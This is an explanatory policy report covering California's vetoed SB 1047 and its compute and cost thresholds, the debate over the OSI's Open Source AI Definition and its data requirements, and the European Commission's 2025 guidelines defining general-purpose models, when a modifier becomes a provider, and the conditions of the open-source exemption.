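California's legislators were the first to try to make "frontier" a legal category. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). After legislators amended the bill in response to industry advice, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the new text 30 to 9.

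The definition of a "covered model" changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations or that met an alternative test of how well they could reasonably be expected to perform. By June Wiener had dropped the alternative test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. These changes gave developers more certainty and particularly helped those that could match the leading models with less compute.

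The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company could not reduce the figure by using its own chips. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023, and at that price the two conditions would have covered much the same models. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have excluded more models above the compute threshold. If prices halved, for example, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would not cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

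The bill required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models, with one of its nine seats reserved for a member of the open-source community, would have to approve the changes. The agency had no power over the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^24, a model that cost $20 million to train would still have been outside the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) offered as reassurance that only new legislation could remove the $100 million minimum.

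The bill imposed heavier duties than the order. Before training, a developer needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required annual outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation.

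### Who answers for a modified copy

The bill dealt with copies and modified versions through a second category, the "covered model derivative", and a separate threshold for fine-tuning (training an existing model on additional data).

| What someone does with a covered model | Status of the result | Whose model it is under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged, or combines it with other software | Derivative | The original developer's |
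| Fine-tunes it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | Derivative | The original developer's |
| Fine-tunes it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | New covered model | The fine-tuner's |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Not listed in the definition | Unclear |

The bill would have had little effect on people who adapt open weights. A start-up that downloaded a covered model and spent $50,000 fine-tuning it on legal documents would not have counted as a developer, so it would have had none of a developer's duties. Only a company that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning could have become one.

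Under the bill, a developer that released a model's weights also had a duty of care for derivatives that strangers might make. The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

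The last row of the table looks like a drafting mistake. In June, any fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold counted as a derivative. The final text added the $10 million condition to both categories, so a cheap fine-tune, read literally, belonged to neither, even though people can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply. The gap would probably have mattered less in practice, because another clause required the developer's safety protocol to cover the risks of modifications in general, including the removal of safeguards.

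Many users of open models feared that the shutdown requirement meant a remote "kill switch". The June text required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" without specifying whose copy. The final bill limited this to copies the developer controlled, so Meta, for example, would not have needed a way to disable a model on somebody else's computer.

No open-weight model at the time met the compute threshold, and even Llama 3.1 405B fell well short. The legislators also did not adopt minimal requirements for open models just below the threshold.

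### Supporters, open-model developers and investors

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047. Their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), lists supporters including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several unions and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise against its risks.

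The companies most likely to train covered models disagreed about the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. All of them could expect to train models that met both conditions before long, so that expectation alone did not determine their positions.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI, said the bill would place undue burdens on open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in many AI start-ups, also opposed it. Few start-ups would ever spend $100 million on a training run, so the bill would have affected most of them indirectly, if Meta or another large developer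 had responded by withholding the model weights that start-ups build on.

This concern was sound, given how the duties worked. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot block dangerous requests, stop users from removing the safeguards, or withdraw the model if the safeguards fail, as it could if it offered the model only through its own servers. The same standard of reasonable care might therefore have allowed a closed release of a model with a seriously dangerous ability and ruled out an open one. Supporters could reply that releasing such a model openly is in fact riskier. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether models at 10^26 operations would be dangerous enough to justify the burden, and in 2024 nobody had released one to test.

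### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Twelve days earlier, he had spoken of a possible "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to the law firm Covington & Burling. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he concentrated on the definition, writing that the central question was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. He argued that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

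The drug-discovery system that generated toxic molecules supports Newsom's point that small models can be dangerous. But a law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for those it covers, and the usual remedy is to widen it. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models. SB 1047 did not, and Newsom could have asked for one. He did not propose a definition that would identify the dangerous small models.

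Newsom's point about basic functions is an argument for regulating uses, as the EU's original 2021 proposal did. It is weaker for general-purpose models, since a model that drafts emails for one customer may be able to help another attack a power grid. SB 1047 also took more account of actual risk than he suggested. Compute and cost determined only which developers had to assess their models, and whether they could release a model then depended on the risk they found. Newsom had better reason to doubt the compute threshold, because nobody could show that danger began anywhere near 10^26 operations.

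Wiener replied the same day in a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He thought the governor was objecting both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text. He also said that, with Congress inactive, developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attributed the bill's failure to the influence of a wealthy industry, though her statement gives no evidence that lobbying decided the outcome.

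These replies defend the need for a law more than they defend its threshold. The release from Wiener's office says the bill would cover "only the most powerful AI systems, costing over $100 million to train", which equates cost with power, an assumption Newsom had questioned. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, more directly addressed the alternative of regulating use. He argued that if developers may build unsafe systems and the law restricts only how people use them, nobody can enforce the restrictions. Newsom's objection to regulating by size was not absolute, since a year later he signed SB 53, which again used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

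## The dispute over what counts as open-source AI, 2022 to 2025

The EU's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models, but its articles do not define "open source". For software, the term has had a settled meaning since 1998, when a group of programmers founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation that approves licences. The OSI began working on a definition for AI in 2022 and published its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Meta, the best-known company to call its models open source, publicly disagreed with the definition. Several veterans of open-source software, including the author of the 1998 software definition, rejected it as too lenient.

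### Source code and trained models

Bruce Perens adapted the Open Source Definition of 1998 from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system. The definition requires a licence to let anyone use, change and redistribute the program. The licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity, so a programmer cannot keep open-source software from a competitor or an arms manufacturer. The developer must also provide the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", a phrase the Open Source Initiative quotes in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*.

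Programmers write software as readable text, which a program called a compiler usually turns into machine instructions. A company that published only the machine instructions could claim that everyone was free to modify them, but hardly anyone would be able to. The "preferred form" rule closes this loophole by requiring the company to publish the same material its own programmers work with.

A trained model has no equivalent of source code, because nobody writes its weights or can read them as a programmer reads code. A developer can modify a model by fine-tuning it, which requires the weights and some new data, or by retraining it from the beginning, which requires the original data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. The preferred form for modification is therefore roughly the weights for fine-tuning, but it includes the data for retraining. The OSI holds that training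 data is important for studying a model but is not necessarily what researchers use to modify one.

### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative defines open-source AI by four freedoms, which it took from the older free software movement. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must release:

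- the model's parameters, including the weights, on terms that the OSI approves
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data, under an OSI-approved licence
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

The data information must cover where all the training data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the datasets that others can download or buy, and say where to find them. Late in the process, the drafters tightened this requirement from "a detailed description" of the data, in the first release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, to "the complete description" in version 1.0.

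The OSI's answers to frequently asked questions divide training data into four classes:

| Training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say in full where to obtain it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say in full where to obtain it |
| Unshareable: for example, patients' records | Describe it in detail |

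For a model trained on patients' records, the description must be good enough for another hospital to create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The duty to share open data appears only in the answers. The definition requires descriptions and lists, so a developer who read it literally could withhold a dataset they were free to publish.

### Drafting and validation

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had planned to finish its definition of open-source AI in 2025. According to OSI's report on the process, its partners feared that by then the term would have lost any clear meaning, or that EU regulators would have written their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to include examples of real systems that met it.

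In February 2024, volunteers in four groups voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a model. The result classed training code and weights as required, but training datasets only as "maybe required". Only the group that examined Meta's Llama 2, which had two Meta employees among its eight members, could cast negative votes. In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam Johnston, a Debian developer and one of the definition's most persistent critics, argued that without those negative votes the count favoured requiring the data. The OSI replied that it had removed the negative votes and got the same result. It also acknowledged that it had drawn the line between "maybe required" and "likely required" arbitrarily, to test a hypothesis.

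The OSI hypothesised that a definition with no data requirement would still include Pythia, a research model whose dataset was under legal challenge, and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. It therefore had a fair idea of which models belonged before it settled the criterion. Testing a definition against clear cases is reasonable. The models then passed and failed as expected, but this is not independent evidence that the criterion is right.

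Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, mostly in May 2024, using drafts of the definition. Most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. The table combines the final results with the reasons given in the forum thread *Initial Report on Definition Validation* and in the Open Source Initiative's mid-process post *Explaining the concept of Data information*.

| Model | Result | Reason |
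|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), T5 (Google) | Passed | Had the required components and terms |
| Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360) | Passed | LLM360 certified its own models |
| BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode) | Would pass with a different licence | Restrictions on use |
| Falcon (TII) | Would pass with a different licence | The earlier post instead cited missing data information |
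| Llama 2 (Meta) | Failed | No data information; licence restricts use |
| Grok (xAI) | Failed | No data information |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | Failed | No data information; no approved licence for the data-processing code |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | Failed | Lacked required components, which the OSI did not specify |

Three of the four models that failed the OSI's test had licences that the OSI approves for software. Mistral and xAI had released their weights under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft had used the MIT licence. These models would have counted as open source if the licence were all that mattered. The OSI's requirements for code and data information therefore exclude some models that could meet the licensing condition of the EU's exemption.

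No reviewer tried to rebuild a model during the validation, so it did not test the central promise of the data requirement, that a skilled person could build an equivalent system. A forum participant who asked about this was told that the listed components were assumed to be sufficient. The OSI calls the results a learning exercise, not a certification, and says it will review legal terms but not individual systems.

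### Why the OSI did not require the data

The right to train on data often does not include the right to publish it. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that the text and data mining exceptions in EU copyright law let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it. Patients may also let researchers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have those records published.

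The law on sharing training data also varies between countries. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia on the Pile, a public dataset that was taken offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile appears to be legal in Japan. The OSI asked whether, if open-source AI had to include its dataset, Pythia would be open source only in Japan, and whether every application built on it would have lost that status when the dataset went offline. Johnston accepted that the applications would have lost it, and compared the case to a Linux distribution whose source code goes offline.

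Some training methods never produce a dataset that anyone could publish. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals can train one model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. The OSI wanted such models to be able to qualify as open source if the developers released the code and instructions for training an equivalent one.

The OSI also thought that requiring developers to publish their training data would put honest ones at a disadvantage. A company that publishes its data gives copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, while one that secretly uses the same material is much harder to sue. Developers who wanted the open-source label would have to rely on openly licensed data, which the OSI expected to support only a tiny niche of models.

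That niche has since grown. Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, reports that the French company Pleias released a dataset of more than two trillion tokens of permissively licensed text in November 2024. This is plenty for a small model, but only about an eighth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

### "No data, no freedom"

Critics reply that a model whose developer withholds the data is not open source, even if the developer has a good reason. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the original four freedoms, accepts that there can be valid moral reasons to keep medical records private. It would still call a model trained on those records non-free, but possibly excusable to use. This answers much of the OSI's legal argument, because whether a developer should publish its data is a separate question from what to call the model if the data stays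 private.

In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), Mo Zhou argued to fellow Debian developers that if a model with secret training data started inserting advertisements into its answers, only the original developer could diagnose and fix the problem. If ordinary open-source software inserted advertisements, a programmer could find the lines responsible, delete them and compile a clean version. Zhou had earlier coined the name "ToxicCandy" for models released under an open-source licence with hidden data.

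Zhou's claim is a little too strong, because fine-tuning might suppress the advertisements. But researchers still would not know where the advertisements came from or whether they might return. They also need the data to compare methods fairly, because if they change a training method and retrain on different data, they cannot tell which change caused an improvement.

An example from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) itself supports the critics. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes how researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a model from the non-profit institute Ai2, and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. They could do this because Ai2 had published the full dataset and copies of the model from different stages of training. But a model can meet version 1.0 of the OSI's definition without offering the dataset.

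Perens believes that training data is the source code of a model and that the 1998 definition already covers it. He told Cassel that a separate definition for AI dilutes the open-source brand and could lead to more definitions, "maybe even one per company". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects, announced that he would run for the OSI's board to get the AI definition repealed.

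A practical weakness of their position is that few people could use the data to rebuild a large model. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that users routinely describe retraining from scratch as infeasible and that access to the full training pipeline has little practical value for most of them. But people can sometimes use the data to study a model without retraining it. An author could search a published dataset for her own books, and a researcher could check whether it contains questions from a test the model later passed.

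### Separate components or grades of openness

Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK and a former OSI board member, doubts that AI needs a definition of open source. A year after version 1.0 came out, she told FOSS Force that people should define openness separately for software, data, models and weights, because each has its own intellectual property rights and licensing needs. She would keep existing definitions where they work and add a new one, such as an "Open Model Definition", only to fill a gap. OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, avoids the term "open source AI" where it can.

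Under Brock's approach, Mistral could accurately describe Mixtral as having open weights and undisclosed data, and nobody would need to argue about whether the model as a whole is open source. The approach is less helpful to a legislator who wants to exempt open-source models, because the law would still have to specify which components a developer must release.

Other critics would keep a single scale but give it several grades. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three. The lowest covers the model with basic documentation, the middle adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the datasets. The AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman proposed six levels, from fully closed to fully open, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025).

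Grades of openness reward developers for disclosing more than the minimum. Japan's National Institute of Informatics publishes its datasets as well as its code. Shuji Sado, who has long promoted open source in Japan, wrote on the OSI's forum that it was unfair for models built on the institute's work to share a label with models whose developers disclose only the minimum about their data. A grade would also suit developers who disclose everything they legally can. Another participant described a model trained on satellite images that its creator may not redistribute, although anyone can download them free from a government server.

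The OSI insists on a single threshold for open-source AI. The Linux and BSD families of operating systems have quite different licences, but both qualify as open source, and the OSI wants the same clear answer for AI. It also argues that governments writing exemptions need to know who qualifies. Governments could use a graded scale for this too, but legislators would have to choose the qualifying grade, which would give companies a reason to lobby over that choice.

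Open Future, a European think tank that worked with the OSI, takes a middle position in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024). It calls the lack of a data requirement the correct choice from the perspective of AI developers, who depend on material collected from the web. But it would have preferred the OSI to reserve "open source" for models with open data and choose another name for the weaker standard.

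### Llama's licence and Meta's case

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under its own licence. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a legal commentary, describes the two most criticised terms. Companies with more than 700 million monthly active users could not use the model under the standard licence, and nobody could use it to improve other large language models.

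The limit of 700 million users applied only to companies that exceeded it on the day Meta released the model. A company the size of Google had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse, while a start-up that passed the limit later kept its rights. Few companies are that large, but the clause still discriminates against a group, which the 1998 definition forbids. The ban on using Llama to improve other models restricted a field of activity, building competitors to Llama. Meta relaxed this ban for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, allowing developers to train other models on Llama's output if the names of any they distributed began with "Llama".

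Meta's acceptable use policy also prohibits certain uses, including military ones, although in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Most people would support at least some of the prohibitions, but open-source advocates object that the developer decides which uses are acceptable and can make exceptions for those it favours. From Llama 3.2 onwards, Meta also refused to license its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to people and companies based in the EU.

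These terms would disqualify Llama under either of the OSI's definitions. Even without them, Llama would not have met the AI definition, because Meta did not provide the required information about its training data.

In a statement to the press in October 2024, Meta argued that no single definition of open-source AI exists and that older definitions do not fit the complexity of current models. It also said that its restrictions help keep people safe. In an essay published with Llama 3.1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emphasised that users who have the weights can fine-tune a model on private data without sending that data to another company, run it cheaply, and avoid depending on a closed provider. *Open AI in the Wild* gives some support to this view, finding that users care more about practical usefulness and control than about formal definitions.

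These benefits are real, but the term "open-weight" would describe them just as well. Google, for instance, calls Gemma 2 "open" but restricts its use. The safety argument may justify a ban on helping to build weapons, but it does not explain the 700-million-user clause, whose clearest effect is to keep Meta's largest competitors from using Llama freely.

### Measuring open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company markets a model as open while withholding or restricting important parts of it. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tried to measure this in 2024. They rated more than 45 generative AI systems as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 points, including training data, weights, documentation, licence and means of access. When they ranked the systems by total score, BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, came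 near the top and Meta's Llama models near the bottom. Many systems that their developers called open source were open-weight at best.

The ranking agrees with the OSI's verdict on Llama, but the two are not entirely independent. The OSI's reviewers could not find all of Mixtral's documents, so they used information from the researchers' public list to decide that the model failed. The methods also differ, since a system such as BLOOM can get a high total for documentation and data and still fail the OSI's test over one clause in its licence.

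*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) graded 45 language models component by component. It gave licences one point for each of five permissions: research use, commercial use, modification, copyright in derivative works, and the choice of a different licence for those works. It classed licences with five points as "restriction free" and those with zero or one as "highly restrictive". A note to the table of scores mentions a limit of 700 million monthly active users, the same as in Llama's licence.

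Such scores are useful for comparing releases, but they depend on what the researchers count. The GNU General Public Licence, which Linux uses and the OSI approves, would still lose a point on this scale because it requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the same licence. Adding up points also gives permission to sell a product the same weight as permission to relicense it, though the first matters far more to most companies.

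### Who benefits from the label

Zuckerberg's essay gives a commercial reason for releasing Llama. Meta does not make its money selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and outside developers improve the tools Meta uses. The open-source label adds goodwill, and in the EU it can reduce paperwork for models below the systemic-risk threshold. A participant in the OSI's validation thread predicted that Meta, Mistral and xAI would keep using the term to escape duties under the AI Act or gain some other market advantage. The motive is plausible, but the participant offered no evidence of it.

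The definition gives research groups such as EleutherAI and Ai2 a distinction that much richer companies lack. EleutherAI endorsed it, and three EleutherAI staff sat in the group that analysed the organisation's model, Pythia. A strict data requirement could have disqualified Pythia because of the legal challenge to the Pile. Large commercial developers gain less than critics sometimes suggest. They can keep their datasets from competitors and copyright holders, but to qualify they must publish their training code and describe all their data. Wolters Kluwer notes that the definition has no exception for trade secrets.

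Johnston accused the OSI of corporate capture, naming Cisco and Google among its sponsors. The results only partly support this charge, because Google's T5 passed but the models from Meta and Microsoft failed. Johnston also had an interest in the dispute, since he was working on an open-source AI operating system for Kwaai, a volunteer-run laboratory. He complained that it would have to compete with less transparent products using the same label.

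### The definition in late 2026

The OSI approves licences, but it has no trademark on "open source" and cannot stop a company from using the term. In 2025 it reported that many people still used "open source AI" to mean open weights only. Perens told FOSS Force that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI as an authority and that open-washing, which the definition was supposed to reduce, was still the problem. Debian has not provided a clear alternative. In 2025 Zhou proposed a general resolution on how Debian's guidelines apply to AI models, but withdrew it in May.

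*What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, found still no consensus on data licences or on who should decide about them. By then the OSI had begun to consider revising its definition. A session listed in All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) was due to give an update on recommendations to the OSI's board for a new version. In autumn 2026 the OSI organised small discussions on the definition's future, with dates in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October, according to Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). On 1 December the OSI's website still listed version 1.0, which a developer could meet without publishing its training data.

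## How the Commission drew the lines in practice, from July 2025

The AI Act does not specify how general a model has to be, when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it, or exactly which licences count as free and open-source. The European Commission addressed these questions in guidelines issued on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It had consulted the public that spring and heard from hundreds of stakeholders, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

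The guidelines do not bind developers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject the Commission's reading. But the Commission alone enforces this chapter of the Act, and it says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer who disagrees with them should therefore expect to defend that view to the Commission.

The Commission can also change the guidelines more easily than the Act. It needs a delegated act to move the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but it can change a number that appears only in the guidelines by issuing a new version.

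### From 10^22 to 10^23

Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Language includes speech and computer code. The European Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and may use benchmarks in future.

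The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 in the final text, where a footnote gives the reason. Several of the Commission's example models fell below 10^23, but universities and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. For example, EleutherAI trained the largest version of Pythia, which has 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. This took roughly 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft threshold but well below the final one.

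Using the Commission's assumptions about the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip, training a model to the final threshold of 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs a little over $110,000, compared with about $11,000 for the draft's 10^22. The draft would have covered models that a university department could afford to train, while the final threshold mostly affects organisations with a substantial training budget.

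The threshold does not depend on who trained the model, so it separates researchers from companies imperfectly. The Commission's annex lists eight unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which puts it below the threshold. Its parameter and token counts match those of Phi-3-mini, a commercial model from Microsoft, so the increase in the threshold helped at least one very large company as well as the researchers it was meant for. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the threshold.

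### Models inside and outside the category

The criterion is only indicative. A model above 10^23 FLOP falls outside the category if it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model below it can exceptionally fall inside. The European Commission gives these examples, among others:

| Model | Training compute | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of material from the internet | 10^24 FLOP | Likely yes |
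| Text model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No |
| Model that only reads text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | No, too narrow |
| Model that only generates music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | No, too narrow |
| Model that only increases the resolution of images | 10^24 FLOP | No, too narrow |
| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, too narrow and wrong type of output |
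| Model that only predicts the weather | 10^24 FLOP | No, too narrow and wrong type of output |

Most of the excluded models used ten times the threshold, so a developer can train a specialised model with that much compute without acquiring any duties under this chapter. The examples are easy cases, though. They don't include a small model that falls inside the category because it is unusually capable, or a model that only writes code. Code counts as text and can serve many purposes, but a model that only writes it is much narrower than a chatbot. Developers of such models have to judge for themselves whether they are covered, and the Commission may later disagree.

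### What counts towards the total

For the 10^25 threshold, developers must count nearly all the compute that improved the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges the weights of two models, it has to count the compute used to train both. The European Commission lets developers leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

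Developers can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to produce outputs from it and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model stays below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the larger one. This exclusion most helps companies that can afford to train a large parent model.

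The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model, so giving it a new version number does not reset the count of training compute. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and added two rounds of further training at 1.5 × 10^24 each would reach a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and have to notify the Commission, even if the model had been on sale for a year.

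Because the permitted error is 30%, a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Providers also make these estimates themselves. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations. In an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about compute and test results.

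### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Companies that use less normally do not become providers.

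| Original model | Its training compute | A modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B, above the systemic-risk threshold | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ordinary model, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Model with systemic risk, compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

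The figure for the 8B model comes from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Further training normally uses the same parameters, so a third of the compute means about a third of the data, or 5 trillion tokens. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of contracts would use about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider.

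When the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold (10^23 or 10^25). For an 8-billion-parameter model, this reduces the allowance from 5 trillion tokens to about 700 billion. Companies that adapt models therefore benefit when the original developer publishes its figures.

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary model by modifying it has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the new one is presumed to be in it too. The company then has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties of that class.

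The relative threshold treats small and large models alike, but it produces odd results. A company that trains a new model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have created a model with systemic risk. If it uses the same amount of compute to modify Llama 3.1 405B, it normally does not even become a provider.

There is also a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a developer releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total is now above 10^25, but the developer's original model is still below the threshold, and the second company has added less than a third of that model's compute. On the indicative criterion, neither would have to notify the Commission. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 about this way of passing a threshold. If the second company added 4 × 10^24, it would become a provider, and its model would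 be presumed to pose systemic risk because the Commission also counts the compute behind inherited weights.

Compute is a particularly poor measure of modifications that remove a model's safeguards. People can often do this with very little fine-tuning, which may greatly increase the risk while using far less than the threshold of a third of the original compute. The Commission could still apply its general test of significant change, but a developer that looked only at the threshold would conclude that it had no duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

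### The open-source test

The open-source exemption depends on the licence, what the provider publishes and whether it charges for the model. The European Commission does not accept a licence that withholds any of the four rights in the Act (access, use, modification and distribution).

The licence may require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms. It may not limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, require a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or require an additional licence from companies with more than a certain number of monthly active users. Developers may verify the identity of people who download the model, but may not discriminate unfairly between them, for instance by country of origin.

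The Commission also lets a licence forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. This is its biggest departure from the tradition of open-source software. The guidelines give no examples of acceptable restrictions. A ban on developing chemical weapons would presumably be allowed, but a ban on all medical uses is harder to judge.

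The usage information a provider publishes with the weights must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build the model into a product.

The Commission interprets payment broadly. A provider forfeits the exemption if:

- the model is free for academics, but businesses or large users have to pay
- users have to buy support, training or maintenance to get access
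- the model is available only on the provider's own platform, and the platform charges for access or shows paid advertisements
- users have to hand over personal data, unless the provider processes it solely for security and without commercial gain

A provider can still sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them. This suits a company such as Mistral, which gives away the weights of some models and earns money from services. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

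### Two definitions applied to two licences

The Commission's conditions overlap with the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) definition, but each is stricter on some points.

| Point | The Commission's test | The OSI's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of use | Any, but proportionate safety restrictions are allowed | Any, without asking permission |
| Modification and sharing | Required | Required |
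| Weights | Public | Available on terms that the OSI approves |
| Training and data-processing code | Not required | Required, under an approved licence |
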